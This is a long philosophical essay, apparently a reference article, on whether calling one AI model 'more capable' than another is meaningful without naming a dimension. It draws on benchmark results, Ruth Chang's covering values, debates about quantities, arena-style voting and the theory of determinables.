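# Whether "model A is more capable than model B" makes sense without naming a dimension

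## What "more capable" claims say and how they can fail

People often call one AI model "more capable" than another in product launches, company safety policies and news stories, frequently without saying what it is better at. But a model may write software, prove theorems, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and it can be better than a rival at one of these and worse at another. Whether "more capable" has a definite meaning on its own depends partly on how comparative words such as "taller" and "healthier" work, and partly on what tests of AI models can show.

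Two models released in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, rank differently depending on the test. They roughly tie on the research group Epoch AI's benchmark index, which pools results from many tests into a single number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, on hand-graded tasks taken from Epoch's own office work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in the same month. On GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable second with 16.4%. Someone who asks which of the two is more capable can therefore find respectable support for either model or for a tie.

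The previous versions of these models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have more published scores side by side. Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Epoch index figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the office-work figures come from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

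| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI for Astra; its page names no one for Fable |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 63.4% | 58.1% | OpenAI for both |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many subjects) | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI for Astra; its page names no one for Fable |
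| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's office work, graded by hand | 65% | 65% | Epoch AI |

OpenAI's announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the table on the same page puts Fable ahead on an index of intelligence. Some of the figures also need qualification. When Fable 5.1 refused a HealthBench question, OpenAI used an answer from another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, so the 58.1% partly reflects a model outside the comparison. The Artificial Analysis gap depends on the edition of the index. A newer edition put both models at 53, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French news site Le Recul. Epoch's 65% is the share of requirements on a grading sheet that the models' work met. Hong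 and colleagues stress that work at that level still fails the task, since Epoch would reject it or send it back if an employee had handed it in.

### Benchmarks, scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe it as a dataset plus a performance metric, which together let testers reuse one decision about what counts as success. A score is the metric's result for one model on one occasion. A ranking orders several models by their scores on a given benchmark.

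A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model. In ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded two results for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI gives the higher figure in its announcement and explains in a footnote that its own harness changes two settings to match real use more closely. Both results are for the same model, so the higher score doesn't show that the model itself became more capable.

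Capability, then, has to be something that can stay the same while scores change. Harding and Sharadin start from a rough idea, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried, and most of their work is defining "reliably" and "tried" precisely. Their running example is a man called Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict may be luck, so Kevin has to succeed over a range of vases. Failure under one set of conditions, such as a badly lit room, does not prove that he lacks the skill. And if he gets every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, he is recognising vases rather than detecting forgeries.

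The full definition addresses each of these worries. A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions (a prompt, a harness, a way of sampling its output), this holds reliably across problems of the relevant kind: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output was directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. Harding and Sharadin use "tries" as shorthand for the if-clause and take no stand on whether models have intentions. Their test for trying uses only the model's behaviour. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt had begun with an order to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would be correct but would not change when 23 became 24, so it would be no evidence that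 the model can add.

The account has a known problem. If training removed a model's inclination to produce hate speech so completely that no prompt could get it to try, most people would say that the model can no longer produce hate speech. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem, borrow a possible solution from the literature on human abilities, and doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case.

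Refusals also affect rankings in practice. Astra and Fable both run behind safety classifiers, separate programs that block certain requests, and these lower their GDPx results in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second leaderboard that excludes those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think a case can be made for either leaderboard as the correct one. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a filter outside the model hides a capability without removing it, which is a reason not to read the first leaderboard as a ranking of capability. The second is fairer, but it contains no information about three fields in which the models may well differ.

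Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing models under identical conditions is not necessarily fair, because a prompt that suits one model may impair another. They conclude, as many testers would resist doing, that each model should get the set-up in which it does best, provided that it is really attempting the task there and the prompt does not give away the answer. HELM, an evaluation framework from Percy Liang and colleagues, instead holds prompts constant across models, for the defensible reason that prompting is something users do. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do with it. If they are right, the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence about Astra's capability than the 62.7%, but a comparison with Fable would be unfair until someone had searched as hard for the harness that suits Fable.

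All of this concerns claims that name a task. Harding and Sharadin analyse "model M is able to X", and their examples of comparison are one model being more capable than another *at code completion*, or writing more convincing phishing emails. Their definition can't be applied to a comparison that names no task. Such a comparison may still be meaningful, since a theory of one kind of sentence may not cover another.

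### Five complaints about one sentence

A listener who objects to the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.2" could mean any of five different things.

The harshest criticism is that, without an "at", the sentence is ill-formed and makes no claim. "The number seven is taller than the number five" fails this way, because numbers have no height and so the comparison can't be right or wrong. But the criticism is hard to maintain in every case. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each next word fragment at random. "Astra is more capable than UNIFORM" looks plainly true, and nobody who hears it needs to ask "at what?". A critic can answer that listeners silently supply a phrase like "at anything you care to mention", but if listeners can complete the sentence, it does make a claim.

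The second complaint is that the sentence is incomplete. "Canada is greater than Japan" is true of land area and false of population. Everyone would understand it in a conversation about territory, but a stranger who found it on a scrap of paper could not tell what the writer was claiming. On this view, the claim about Astra and Fable can be true in one context and false in another. It is false when said at Epoch about Epoch's office work, but true when said about the GDPx fields, if the benchmark is a fair guide to them.

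Someone else may think the sentence is complete but false, like "K2 is taller than Everest". This critic points to the 17-point gap on Epoch's tasks and concludes that Fable is the more capable model. That accepts that there is a fact about which model is more capable overall, so the critic must explain why a 17-point lead on one organisation's tasks should outweigh a tie on the index and a loss on GDPx.

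The claim may also be complete but indeterminate. Suppose one sixty-year-old woman has a strong heart but crippling back pain, and another has no pain but high blood pressure. Even a competent doctor with full records of both might be unable to say which is healthier, because the meaning of "healthier" and the facts about the two women may not be enough to settle the matter.

The last complaint is that the sentence may be true but nobody knows whether it is. Shakespeare may have been taller than Marlowe. Height is a single, well-understood quantity, and each man had one, but no surviving record shows who was taller. On this view, either Astra or Fable is more capable, or they are exactly level, but the tests so far are too few and too uneven to show which.

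These complaints call for different responses. If the truth is merely unknown, more testing will help. If the claim is indeterminate, more testing won't help, just as another scan wouldn't help in the case of the two women. If the claim is incomplete, it makes sense to ask the speaker what they meant. An unknown truth and an indeterminate claim are easy to confuse because informed people may disagree in both cases. The complaints also differ in how widely they apply. Whether a sentence is ill-formed or incomplete depends mostly on its form, so a critic who makes either complaint about comparing Astra with Fable should expect to make it about comparing Astra with UNIFORM. A comparison can be false, indeterminate or of unknown truth for one pair of models but not for another.

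### Must the speaker name a dimension, or need there only be one?

A dimension is a respect in which a model can do better or worse, such as coding or mathematics. "The claim needs a dimension" can mean that the speaker has to name one, so that saying "more capable" without a phrase like "at coding" is defective. It can also mean only that there has to be one, which the context or the word itself may supply. People say "it is raining" without naming a place, for example, although rain always falls somewhere. The dimension of "taller" is always height, but listeners need context to tell which dimension "greater" refers to.

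"Capable" might behave like any of these. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented GPT-6.2 Astra, he called its "intelligence and capability" extraordinary and named no dimension. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Altman and credits the model with very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what its user wanted. The two men could agree on every observable fact about Astra and still rank it differently against Fable if only one of them counts understanding the user as part of being capable. Altman's failure to name a dimension is harmless if his audience can tell which he meant, or if there is such a thing as overall capability for the word to refer to. If neither is true, adding test results will not fix the claim. So a person may consistently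 hold that speakers need not name a dimension and that "more capable" makes sense only because there is one they could have named. A more radical possibility is that two models can be compared as wholes, without comparing them in any particular respect.

A claim can name a dimension, as in "Astra is better at mathematics", or a benchmark, as in "Astra scores higher on FrontierMath Tier 4". The benchmark claim is easier to check, but it can't replace the claim about mathematics, because either could be true without the other. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It did so largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on problems built so that the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Its high scores were therefore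 little evidence of whether it could follow an inference.

Benchmarks for the same dimension can also rank models differently. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work that OpenAI lists under coding, GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) also found Astra ahead. But Lee reports that Fable leads by 167 to 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering benchmarks. Someone who says "Fable is more capable at coding" has named a dimension but still has to defend their choice of evidence. Many other dimensions have no benchmark. Harding and Sharadin think most capabilities lack one, and that some, such as writing beautiful poetry or making new scientific discoveries, may never have a good one. A rule that every "more capable" claim must cite a benchmark would forbid saying that one model writes better poems than another, even though readers might easily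 be able to tell.

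## Identifying the respect in which two models are compared

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be ranked only in some respect. Her example in *Dao Article Discussion* is the sentence "This bowl of pudding is greater than that shoe". The speaker might mean greater in length, in mass, or in usefulness as something to throw. A listener who doesn't know which can't agree or disagree, because the sentence expresses only part of a thought. Chang calls the missing part a covering consideration, or a covering value when it is a value such as beauty or justice. She concludes that every ranking comparison has three places: x is better than y with respect to V. The third place is easy to overlook when the comparative word already supplies it, as "taller" supplies height.

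In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) sets out the reasoning by comparing philosophy with pushpin, an old children's game. Philosophy is better for gaining understanding but worse for relaxing or for training hand and eye. "Philosophy is better than pushpin" is not a complete claim, because the words fit several claims, some true and some false, and nothing in the sentence singles one out. A listener who finds it plainly true has already assumed a respect in which to compare them, probably something like intrinsic worth.

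Chang offers this argument more as a challenge than as a proof. Anyone who disagrees has to produce a comparison that people can understand without supplying a respect, and she considers the most likely candidates. A monist, who believes that only one thing is ultimately valuable, might say that comparisons don't need to mention it because they all concern it. Chang answers that this one thing, such as happiness, is still the respect in which things are compared, even if no one mentions it. Likewise, if researchers found that one underlying quantity explained all the differences between AI models, speakers could leave it out of their sentences, but they would still be comparing the models in that respect.

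Chang treats "all things considered" as a placeholder for a particular respect, although the phrase seems to name none. A department hiring a philosopher considers different things from a diner choosing a dessert. Efficiency counts for more than kindness if the phrase stands for economic well-being, but for less if it stands for moral goodness, so nobody can say which counts for more until they know what the phrase stands for. "Overall" works the same way when a company calls its model more capable overall. The company implies that it has taken several things into account, but a listener still needs to know which things, and how much each one counts.

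### How listeners find the missing respect

Speakers often leave out the covering consideration, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that listeners can often get it from the context. When two lawyers are choosing a model to review contracts and one asks which is more capable, the other understands the question to be about reviewing contracts.

Judith Jarvis Thomson made a parallel argument about "good" in a 1997 article, *The Right and the Good*, and again in her Tanner Lectures, *Goodness and Advice* (1999). She observes that people who say "that's good" may mean that the thing is a good fountain pen, that it is good for making cheesecake, that it is good for Alfred or that it tastes good. Listeners need context to tell which is meant. To test whether good things share a single property of goodness, Thomson tries the comparative. St Francis was good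 and chocolate is good, so if they shared such a property, it should be possible to ask which had more of it, but "Was St Francis better than chocolate?" makes no sense. She concludes that whatever is good is good in some particular way.

"Capable" gives a similar result. A forklift and Claude Fable 5.2 are both capable, but asking which is more capable is baffling unless there is a job to be done. The same question about two language models sounds ordinary. This may be because people generally compare language models in a particular respect, or only because the people who ask have read the same benchmark tables and assume they all mean the same thing.

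Thomson's target was G. E. Moore, who built his ethics on goodness and held that people act rightly when they make the world as good as they can. If "good" always means good in some way, then "the best world" has no meaning until someone specifies the way. Tucker, in *Simply Good*, replies that she attacked the wrong property. A kind of goodness that belonged to whatever was good in any way would be useless, because everything would have it. Even a thing that was good in no other way would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way. But on Tucker's reading, Moore used the unqualified word "good" for the narrower property of intrinsic goodness, which depends only on a thing's own nature.

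Both parts of this reply also apply to capability. Every model is "capable of something or other", even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks its words at random, so people can't be ranking models by that. Yet someone could say that the unqualified word "capable" refers to one specific ability, such as solving unfamiliar problems, and that this is another respect in which models can be compared, in addition to coding and mathematics. Thomson's examples can't rule this out, since they concern how people use a word and not what abilities models have. Anyone who makes this claim needs to explain what the ability is and how to tell which model has more of it.

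Relying on context also makes it easy to change the respect without noticing. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays describes someone choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. They want whichever will give more pleasure, but they don't know whether they would like the concert, so they choose by novelty instead. That may be reasonable, but they are now comparing the two in a different respect, and the concert's novelty does not show that it would be more enjoyable. People who compare AI models often do much the same. For example, they want to know which model is more capable at legal work, can't find a test they trust, and quote a general index because it scores both models.

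Chang also imagines a piano competition judge who defends the choice of winner by saying that she played the judge's favourite Chopin. The runner-up can fairly object that this is no reason for her to win, because the prize is for musical talent. Similarly, being cheaper or replying faster may be an excellent reason to buy a model, but it bears on whether the model is more capable only if price or speed is part of what "capable" means.

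### When the respect does not apply

Some respects don't apply to the things people try to compare. Nobody can rank rotten eggs against the number nine by taste, even though the eggs taste terrible, because a number is not the sort of thing that could have a taste. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, calls such pairs noncomparable with respect to tastiness. A thing can be compared by taste only if "tasty" could apply to it, even if the thing isn't tasty. Lamps, buildings and excrement all meet this condition, because it is simply false that they are tasty.

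Incomparability is a different failure, in which V applies to two things but it is false that either is better with respect to V, that they are equally good, or that they stand in any other such relation. Chang believes there is one other such relation, parity, which holds between comparable things when neither is better and they are not equal. Incomparability is also relative to a respect. As Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value. Incomparability differs from indeterminacy, where it is neither true nor false that one thing is better.

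"Seven is taller than five" fails because the numbers are noncomparable with respect to height. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.2 does not fail in that way, because both models produce answers that can succeed or fail. UNIFORM does too, so "capable" applies to it even though, like the lamp, it does very badly. The harshest objection to "more capable", that the sentence is ill-formed, therefore has little support when we compare language models.

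It is less clear how to compare models on a narrower dimension. Suppose one model accepts only text, and a fifth of the questions in a benchmark are about photographs. The tester can enter a zero for those questions, as if the model had tried and failed, or leave them blank, as if they lay outside its range. If the model gets 90% of the other questions right, its average is 72% with the zeros and 90% with the blanks. Chang's statements on this differ. Her 2013 article allows a comparison if the respect applies to at least one of the two items, whereas the chapter on value incomparability requires it to apply to both. A model that can see may therefore beat the text-only model at reading photographs on the first view, but on the second the two can't be compared in that respect. A buyer who needs photographs read will reject the text-only model either way, but the choice between zeros and blanks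 can change its place in a ranking that averages the results.

Almost any two things can be compared in some respect. Chang, for example, finds the number four more pleasant to contemplate than a lamp. Showing that two models can be compared in some respect therefore establishes little. They need to be comparable in the respect that matters to the person asking.

### How much the word "capable" settles

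Chang's thesis distinguishes generic relations, such as "better than", which need a respect to be supplied, from specific ones, such as "kinder than", which already include one. "Kinder than" means "better than with respect to kindness". By the same pattern, "more capable than" means "better than with respect to capability", so its third place is already filled, unlike that of "greater than". On Chang's account, then, "Astra is more capable than Fable" is a complete sentence in a way that the one about the pudding and the shoe is not.

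A critic can still object that "with respect to capability" adds very little. Some philosophers think a general label is enough to make a comparison. They would say that accomplishment is more important than pleasure with respect to "prudential value", where the phrase only names the group of things that make a life go well. Chang calls such a label a bare covering concept. She compares the view to believing that the heavens contain a set of books, one titled "Prudence" and another "Aesthetics", each listing values in order of importance. If such books existed, accomplishment would outrank pleasure, and the ranking would need no further explanation.

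Chang does not believe in the books. Whether accomplishment matters more than pleasure depends on a substantive conception of a good life, and someone who thinks the good life is luxurious will put pleasure first. Even human life does not outrank good food in every choice. An emergency doctor who could spend twenty hours a day saving lives, but stops after sixteen and sometimes eats well, has not misjudged what a life is worth. What matters in the doctor's own life is a balance of several things, and Chang thinks some substantive value of this kind always lies behind a ranking that looks abstract.

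It matters whether "capability" is only a label for a group of abilities or has more content than that. Chang's example of a value with more content is philosophical talent, whose parts include originality, insight, clarity and a grasp of history. These parts do not count equally. If history counted for more than originality, Chang says, people would be talking about some other quality. Someone who asks how talented a philosopher is, and hears only about her grasp of history, may reasonably ask how original and clear she is.

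Capability has a little of this structure. Someone who hears only that a new model writes excellent limericks would think it odd to call it more capable than Astra, and will want to know whether it can reason or write software. But people who fully understand the word disagree about whether mathematics counts for more than medicine. Sam Altman and Zvi Mowshowitz may not even agree on whether understanding what a user wants is part of capability. The word's meaning therefore rules out some rankings but leaves many open. It is enough to compare Astra with UNIFORM, because Astra would rank higher on any sensible conception of capability. To compare Astra with Fable, a speaker needs a more definite conception, and two speakers with different conceptions can both be right.

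Chang has a more ambitious view about how such conceptions work. When several considerations conflict, she thinks, a single more comprehensive value, often without a name, includes them as parts and settles how much each one counts. The philosopher James Okapal argues that she has not made the case. In one of her examples, a department must choose between Eff, who has great technical skill, and Gee, who is more enjoyable as a teacher. Chang says that without knowing the circumstances even God could not tell which quality gives the stronger reason, because there is no fact about it. Okapal replies that this explanation only repeats her conclusion. Someone who believes that values have a fixed order of importance will say that there is a fact and that God knows it.

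Chang also argues that people could not genuinely disagree about how to weigh the considerations unless they had a comprehensive value in common to disagree about. In Okapal's counterexample, two friends with identical wine cellars are going to the same dinner. Both follow the rule of bringing the wine that suits the food better, unless the other is so much better in quality that it makes up for the difference. One brings a Chablis she knows is good, and the other brings a Hungarian white that suits the dish better but that neither has tasted. They agree on the rule but disagree about what it requires, because "suits" and "so much better" are imprecise and they lack some of the facts. Two engineers could disagree in the same way over a rule such as "use the model that is better at coding, unless the other is far better at following instructions", without either having to believe in a further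 quantity called capability.

These objections do not refute the three-place argument, because the wine rule and the engineers' rule both specify the respects that count. In Chang's chapter, V can stand for several considerations, which may be related in any way or merely listed. The claim that a ranking needs one or more respects does not depend on the stronger claim that those respects are parts of a single thing that determines their weights. But people who say "more capable overall" often seem to assume the stronger claim about coding, mathematics and the rest. If Okapal is right, people's ability to choose between models is no evidence that such a thing exists.

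### Comparing whole models or amounts of capability

One might try to avoid these difficulties by comparing two models directly, as wholes, without asking how much of anything each one has. Philosophers who study quantities have developed a version of this idea. A bowling ball is more massive than a tennis ball. One explanation is that the bowling ball has a mass of about six kilograms, the tennis ball has a mass of about sixty grams, and the first mass is greater than the second. A rival view is that the relation between the balls is more basic, and kilograms are a convenient way to record many such relations. Sider, in *Comparativism versus Absolutism*, takes the names for these positions from the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta. Absolutists think that facts like "x has 5 kg mass" are more fundamental than facts like "x is more massive than y", and comparativists think the reverse.

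"More capable" has two readings. In a property-wise comparison, each model has some amount of capability, and one model is more capable because its amount is greater. In an object-wise comparison, the relation holds directly between the two models, and any numbers are assigned afterwards.

The property-wise reading requires capability to come in amounts. According to Eddon, in *Quantitative Properties*, quantities have both an order and distances. A two-gram object is less massive than a twenty-gram object, and it is closer in mass to a one-gram object than to the twenty-gram one. Numbers represent mass well because they also have an order and distances. We could use numbers to represent kinds of shoe too, with 1 for sneakers and 2 for dress shoes, but we would learn nothing about shoes from the numbers. Anyone who says that Astra has more capability than Fable because it has more index points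 has to show that the points are more like grams than like the shoe numbers.

An object-wise reading requires less, since "A is more capable than B" can be true even if nobody can say by how much, or if there is no such amount. But Eddon shows that anyone who starts from a relation such as "twice as massive as" must state the rules it obeys, and then show that the order and the distances follow from them. If three objects weigh two, four and eight grams, each is twice as massive as the one before, so the same relation holds between neighbours both times. Yet the four-gram object is closer in mass to the two-gram one than to the eight-gram one. Eddon argues that a well-known theory by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter gets this wrong. Someone who treats "more capable than" as basic may not need distances, but they at least need the relation to form an order, which requires that if A is more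 capable than B, and B than C, then A is more capable than C.

Absolutists and comparativists also disagree about whether everything could have had twice its actual mass. Eddon notes that this seems to be a real possibility, and that relational theories have trouble describing it because all the ratios would stay the same. Comparativists argue that physics can do without absolute masses if they make no detectable difference. Sider likens this to the classic argument that physics doesn't need a fact about what is really at rest, because no experiment would show it if the whole universe were moving uniformly faster. Sider prefers to base the argument against absolute masses on the point that they would explain nothing.

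Capability at a named task is different. If every model became better at mathematics overnight, people would notice the next day, because the models would solve problems they had failed before. The problems provide a standard that does not depend on other models, so an absolute level of mathematical capability can help explain which problems a model solves. It is harder to say what the standard would be for capability in general.

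The object-wise reading still needs a covering consideration. A comparativist about mass has to distinguish "more massive than" from "longer than", because a drinking straw is longer than a golf ball but less massive. Comparativists do without amounts of mass, but they still compare objects in respect of mass. To drop the respect as well, they would need either the straw or the ball to be simply greater than the other, which raises the same problem as comparing the pudding and the shoe.

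Chang's own theory holds both that every comparison has a covering value and that comparisons partly constitute that value. What philosophical talent is depends on verdicts about particular packages of it, such as the verdict that a large amount of sublime talent beats a small amount of quirky talent. If capability is similar, clear verdicts like the one about Astra and UNIFORM help determine what it is, so it is not a standard that was fixed before anyone compared two models. The theory offers little help in hard cases, though. If the verdict on Astra and Fable helps determine what capability is, nobody can settle that verdict by appealing to what capability is.

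### Head-to-head votes and test scores

Leaderboards that rank models by votes come closer than other rankings to comparing models as wholes. Chatbot Arena made these sites popular in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side and picks the better one. Visitors don't have to score either answer or explain what was good about it.

The site then needs a way to turn many thousands of votes into a ranking. A standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a single positive number s, its strength, and that these numbers fix the chance of winning any contest:

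P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60% of its contests with B, the result fits A being 1.5 times as strong as B, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. If B wins two thirds of its contests with C, then B is twice as strong as C. That makes A three times as strong as C, so the formula predicts that A will win 75% of their contests, even if no voter has compared them. The prediction may be wrong. Voters may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of strengths can fit all the results.

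The formula fixes only the ratios between strengths. If the site multiplied every strength by ten, every prediction would stay the same, so there is no fact about how strong a model is apart from how it does against others. Comparativists take the same view of mass. If all the models on the site improved together and each kept winning the same share of its contests, their strengths would not change, although a mathematics test would show the improvement.

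The ranking based on votes needs a covering consideration, even though nobody told the voters what to look for. Chang's thesis describes a person who would choose skiing over hiking for the pleasure, hiking over a holiday in the Bahamas to save money, and the Bahamas over skiing for something more exotic. These preferences form a circle, but Chang sees no inconsistency in them, because each concerns a different respect. Preferences can form an order, or fail to, only when they concern the same one. Voters also have different reasons. One picks the answer that is correct, another the one that is easier to read. But every vote records which answer a visitor preferred, on a prompt that the visitor happened to send, and this is the ranking's covering consideration.

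The prompts matter as much as the voters. Imagine that A wins 80% of the votes when the prompt is about coding and 40% when it asks for help with a letter, and that visitors send nothing else. The strengths then depend on how many of them are programmers:

| Share of prompts about coding | Votes won by A | Strength of A, if B's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.50 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.79 |

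A leads in the first row, ties in the second and trails in the third, although neither the models nor the voters' tastes have changed. A site could publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt, which many people would find more useful, but it would then be naming the dimensions on which it compares the models.

A test score is a property of a single model. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is the share of the problems it got right, and it would be 97.6% if no other model existed. The comparison comes when someone puts the figure next to Fable 5.1's. Tests and voting sites also differ in the covering consideration, the respect in which models are compared. A test's makers choose the problems in advance and decide what counts as a correct answer, whereas visitors do both on a voting site. Voters can prefer a confident, well-written answer that is wrong, particularly if they asked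 because they did not know the answer. A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct solution even if it is hard to read. The same model can therefore lead one ranking and trail in the other without a mistake in either.

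## Deciding what the dimensions of capability are

Coding and mathematics might be kinds of capability, as scarlet and navy are kinds of colour, or aspects of any capability, as brightness is an aspect of any colour. The difference matters for ranking models overall, because comparing kinds of a thing requires a different method from combining its aspects.

### Colours, shades and abilities

The logician W. E. Johnson introduced the standard vocabulary in *Logic, Part I* (1921). A determinable is a general property, such as colour or shape, and its determinates are specific ways of having it, such as red or circular. Johnson contrasts "Red is a colour" with "Plato is a man". Plato belongs with other men because they are all human. Johnson thinks that red, green and yellow share no such further feature, and that they belong together because of the special way they differ. Red is opposed to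 blue in a way that it is not opposed to circular.

"Determinable" and "determinate" are relative terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that red is a determinate of colour but a determinable of scarlet. Determinates at the same level normally exclude each other. A surface can't be both red and blue all over, but it can be both red and scarlet all over, because scarlet is a way of being red.

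Coding ability is not related to capability as scarlet is to red. If coding ability and mathematical ability were determinates of capability at the same level, no model could be good at both, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are.

Another of Johnson's observations leads to the same conclusion without relying on exclusion. If two objects are exactly the same shade of yellow, whatever is true of the colour of one is true of the colour of the other. Two models with exactly the same coding ability could still differ greatly in capability if one of them is hopeless at mathematics. An exact level of coding ability therefore can't be a complete way of being capable. This argument holds even if exclusion has exceptions and capability is more like taste than colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a sauce that is both sour and sweet,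 which may be such an exception, but two equally sour sauces can still taste quite different.

Brightness is a better comparison than scarlet. Johnson notes that a colour can vary in hue, brightness and saturation, and that an exact description must give all three. Philosophers now call these the determination dimensions of colour. In *The Determinable-Determinate Relation* (2006), Eric Funkhouser based a theory on them, treating each dimension as an axis, so that colour is a three-dimensional space. An exact shade is a point in the space, red is a region, and scarlet is a smaller region inside red. Brightness is one of the axes, which is why people don't list "bright" as another colour alongside red and blue.

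If capability works the same way, coding and mathematics are axes, and a model's whole capability profile is a point. Profiles pass the exclusion test, because a model whose levels are 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics can't also have levels of 70 and 90. The profile is therefore the better candidate for a determinate of capability, and coding is a dimension along which profiles differ. Kyle Kirby makes a similar proposal about value in *The Aesthetic Dimension of Value*. James Shelley had claimed that aesthetic value is a determinate of value. Kirby replies that it lacks some standard features of a determinate and is better understood as a determination dimension.

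The comparison with colour is weakened by the fact that models can have some abilities without others. Johnson counts colour as a single property, despite its three variables, because they can't occur separately. Nothing has a hue without some degree of brightness. But *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, eight marks out of ten for general knowledge and none for seeing or hearing. GPT-4 could still be placed on the axis for hearing, at zero, but capability may be less like colour than like Johnson's example of how botanists classify plants. They record features such as the number of seed leaves, the position of the stamens and the form of the flower. These are separate determinables, and a type of plant is a combination of determinates, one from each. Some determinables don't apply to every plant, since a plant without petals has no petal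 arrangement to record.

What we can compare depends on which picture is right. Johnson says that people call qualities comparable when they fall under the same determinable, and incomparable when they fall under different ones. On the botanical picture, a level of coding ability and a level of mathematical ability would be as incomparable as a colour and a shape. "Capability" would then be the name of a classification, like "plant type", and asking which of two models has more capability would be like asking which of two plants has more plant type.

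### Why a determinable may not provide a ranking

Even if capability is a single determinable, "more capable" may not make sense in the way that "more massive" does. Johnson argues that determinates of one determinable can be compared, but he compares the differences between them. For example, red differs more from yellow than from orange. It doesn't follow that yellow is more or less coloured than red, and it's unclear what that would mean. The determinates of mass do run from less to more, but being a determinable doesn't guarantee such an order.

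Even comparisons of similarity can lack a clear answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon.

Suppose model A has levels of 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, B has 78 and 63, and C has 50 and 90. A is more similar to B than to C, but we cannot tell from that similarity which of the three is most capable.

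Unlike hue, each dimension of capability has a better and a worse end. If a fourth model had levels of 70 and 50, A would be better at both things, and few people would hesitate to call A more capable. But ordered dimensions do not guarantee an overall order. Brightness and saturation each run from less to more, yet nobody can use them to say whether pale pink or dark crimson is more coloured. Ranking A against C requires a further rule for ordering profiles. The theory of determinables adds at most the constraint that two models with exactly the same profile are equally capable.

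### Other accounts of "capable"

One might object that capability shouldn't be compared with colour, because it is always capability to do something, as in Harding and Sharadin's definition. On this view, calling a model "capable" without naming a task means that it can do a good many tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers have tested AI, describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs that researchers infer from the results. It treats general intelligence as an ability that covers all cognitive tasks.

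"More capable" could mean "able to do more tasks". That is clear enough when one model can do everything another can and more. But when each can do things the other can't, someone has to count the tasks, which is hard. Adding two-digit numbers might be one task and adding three-digit numbers another. Someone who counts each length of number as a separate task can list any number of arithmetic tasks, and so give the model that is better at arithmetic as large a lead as they like.

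The linguist Galit Sassoon offers an account that counts dimensions instead. "Healthy", unlike "tall", has several dimensions, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Sassoon, in *The type of adjectives*, proposes that "healthy" contains a hidden quantifier, a word like "all" or "some". To be healthy is to meet the standard in every relevant respect, and to be sick is to be sick in at least one. In general, if D is the set of relevant dimensions, an adjective of this kind applies to x when

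(number of dimensions in D on which x meets the standard) ≥ n

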